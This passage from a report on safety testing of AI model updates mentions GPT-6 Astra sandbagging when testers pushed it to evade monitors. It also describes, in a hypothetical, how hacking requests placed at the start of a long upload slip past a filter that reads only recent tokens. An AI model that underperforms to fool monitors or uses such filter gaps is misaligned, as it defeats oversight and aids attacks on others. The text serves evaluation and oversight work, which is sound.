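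OpenAI had to interpret a similar alarm when it tested how well a second model could detect GPT-5.4 Thinking's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Scores fell substantially in two groups of tests. After reading samples, OpenAI concluded that faulty grading probably caused much of the fall, but it could not fully rule out a real change in one of the groups. It plans to leave both groups out of future system cards until it has repaired them. That is reasonable if the repair comes soon, because OpenAI might miss a real decline without those tests.

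Monitors can also miss sandbagging, as OpenAI found when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade them.

### The same product with safeguards on

The company then turns on every safeguard and tests the product that customers will use.

| Test | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking requests blocked, in a short message | 95 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Same requests at the end of a 600,000-token upload | Too long to submit | 91 of 100 |
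| Same requests at the start of a 600,000-token upload | Too long to submit | 12 of 100 |
| Web pages whose hidden instructions the model obeyed | No web access | 0 of 300 |
| Long conversations in which the model noticed signs of distress | 81 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

The third row contains the most important finding. The filter still checks only the newest 200,000 tokens, which used to be all the model could read. The model can now read more, so an attacker can put a request at the start of a long upload, where the model reads it but the filter doesn't.

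If getting past the filter and completing the task are independent, an attack on the old product succeeded 5% × 6% = 0.3% of the time. An attack on the new one succeeds 88% × 21%, or about 18% of the time, roughly 60 times as often. The hacking gain alone would have multiplied the rate by 3.5, and the gap in the filter alone would have multiplied it by about 18.

The clean result on hidden instructions covers only attacks that the testers knew about, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI gives a similar warning about its prompt injection tests, which came from the same data as the training examples.

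A perfect block rate sometimes means that the sandbox failed to start or that the test account had stricter settings than customer accounts have. Testers should include some harmless tasks to check that the product works and that the filter isn't blocking ordinary use.

### The full assessment

The hacking result warrants a full assessment. The developer can carry out the Frontier Model Forum's three kinds of assessment in order, first comparing models, then testing bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and finally simulating an attack if no bottleneck remains.

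The invented company has already found that the model can now get past the main bottleneck, so it moves to a simulation. Outside specialists connect the model to a copy of a corporate network. The model completes the attack in four of 20 runs with open web access, and in none of 20 when it can reach only a list of approved sites. Zero in 20 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, but the restriction makes an attack harder.

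Meanwhile, engineers repair the filter so that it reads the whole input in overlapping pieces. It now blocks 93 of 100 requests placed at the start of a long upload, but only 58 when the testers split each request across five places far apart. The repair is not enough on its own, because with open web access an attack of this kind would still succeed about 9% of the time (42% × 21%), 29 times as often as on the old product.

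If the launch date determines when an assessment ends, or if the decision-makers don't see the results until the day before launch, managers may treat an unfinished test as a passed one.

### Choosing what to release

The developer can choose among five decisions, or combine them for different features.

| Decision | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Results are within the limits set in advance | Relies on the tests having covered the important uses |
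| Staged release | Remaining doubts concern ordinary use, and early harm would be limited | Small groups rarely show rare problems |
| Verified users only | Professionals need an ability that would be dangerous in other hands | Vetting can fail, and criminals can steal accounts |
| Delay | The developer knows how to fix the fault | Users wait for useful features |
| Rollback | A released change is causing harm and the old version is safer | It doesn't undo harm that has already happened |

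The invented company delays the launch by three weeks to finish repairing the filter. It then releases the larger context window in stages. Everyone gets the sandbox, but it can reach only approved sites, such as software documentation. Only verified security teams get open web access, and the company monitors their sessions.

The stages catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a problem affects one user in 100,000, a first group of 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Attackers may also wait until the feature reaches everyone.

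A developer has to keep the old version ready and practise switching back to make rollback possible. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had tested a rapid rollback of a full model within the previous year. It also reported testing switching off single capabilities, such as web browsing, for all users. Switching off one tool is often better than a full rollback, because the rest of the product keeps working.

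A model withdrawn from the developer's own service may still be available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. That was an ordinary retirement. To withdraw a model faster in an emergency, a developer would need an agreement with each host that allows it to do so.

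A developer can't roll back weights that people have downloaded. Each copy works without the developer's servers and keeps working after the developer publishes a safer version. Its owner can copy it again, run it without filters and train it to stop refusing. Later tests can still warn defenders and inform the next release, but a developer that plans to release weights should test them beforehand with the tools and budgets that users might add later. If the invented company had published its weights, anyone could have built the sandbox and obtained the hacking gain without the company's filter or restrictions.

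### Reporting the decision and watching the release

The company's report should state which versions it covers, which configuration the company tested, which results it reused and why, what it found, and what would make it reconsider. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The report should also include the false alarm in biology, so that readers can judge whether the company dismissed it for good reasons. Readers cannot check a bare statement that "the update does not significantly change the model's risk".

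Corrections belong in the same document. OpenAI's card for Astra opens with a dated change log, which shows that six days after publication the company clarified how its alignment tests related to training. Readers who had relied on the first version could see what had changed.

After the release, the company watches for attacks, complaints and new techniques that outsiders publish. It decides in advance what will make it act. In the invented case, if one attack on an outside system is confirmed, the company suspends open web access for everyone until staff have investigated.

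A monitor that reports nothing may have stopped working. To check, the hypothetical company runs 50 known harmful jobs through its product each week in a safe test environment and counts how many the monitor catches.

### Matching a served model to its evaluation

A customer or regulator who reads a good evaluation report still needs to know whether it describes the model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined this in their Silent Updates Scorecard. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, using 29 questions worth a total of 37 points. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4.

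| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publish measured safety results | 7 |
| Document a version that customers can select and that will not change | 5 |
| Publish which exact version a general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Point out safety-relevant changes in their release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact version they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

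Most of the companies therefore publish serious safety tests, but outsiders can't confirm that the results apply to the model they receive. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not connect those names to the versions programmers select, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

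One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Small differences in the ranking mean little. Cohere scored 22 points to OpenAI's 23 but had the higher percentage because some questions did not apply to Cohere.

The scorecard also relies only on public evidence, so a company may keep excellent private records and still score badly. Meta's interface was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The finding that no company allows a full match is more reliable than the average score, because one counterexample would refute it and the researchers looked for one. The finding describes what companies disclosed in the first half of 2026, and their disclosures may have changed since.

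### Fixed versions, hashes and outside checks

A fixed version identifier lets customers keep using one version until they choose to move, while the company can redirect a general name, or alias, to a new model. Even a fixed identifier may cover only the weights, so the company could still change a filter without changing the identifier.

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by such a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later check that the served version still has the same hash.

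This shows that the technique is practical, but with a closed model the customer must trust the host to report the hash honestly. To show that the whole product matches, the hash would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and tool settings. A company could keep these confidential by letting an independent assessor calculate the hash.

Outsiders can also look for changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 times for a number between one and ten, and it answers "seven" 400 times. If it answers "seven" only 300 times when the test is repeated a month later, something has almost certainly changed. The test doesn't show what changed or whether it matters, and a harmless question can't reveal whether a filter for harmful questions has weakened.

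*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects examples of unannounced changes. In one, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. One added line of explanation can stop a program from running, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse at programming. In another, errors at Anthropic in August 2025 misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody had planned that change, so a trigger that relied on planned updates would have missed it.

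Chishti and colleagues recommend that businesses set their own conditions for accepting an update and test each kind of risk separately. For a programming assistant, the conditions might be that 95% of database code passes its tests and that there are no security failures. In a small trial with Claude models, the researchers ran each prompt three to five times. That is too few for a strict rule, because a model that fails one time in ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time. A business can apply such conditions only if the provider lets it keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

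Contracts can also discourage outside checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor inside a company can examine records that outsiders don't see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

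METR's first publications under this arrangement show both its value and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement about the threshold.

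METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

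OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for assessors that include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the pledge remains unmet.

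The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support that reading. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to review selected alignment tests and a handful of models, including their raw reasoning. It says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

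Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work.

Access does not give an assessor authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has. METR acknowledges the ties. Its disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic in public, but METR can't make Anthropic run a test or stop a release. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will at least not depend on an invitation from the company.

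The timing of an assessment matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead assessed whole companies, in an exercise it designed to repeat periodically rather than at each release.

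Neither Transluce's nor Apollo's pilot is designed to check whether OpenAI re-tests its products after updates. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer, a method that would suit this job well. For example, a company might claim that over the past six months it ran a light evaluation before releasing each new tool. An assessor with access to the change records, test results and release dates could check that claim against ten tools picked at random.
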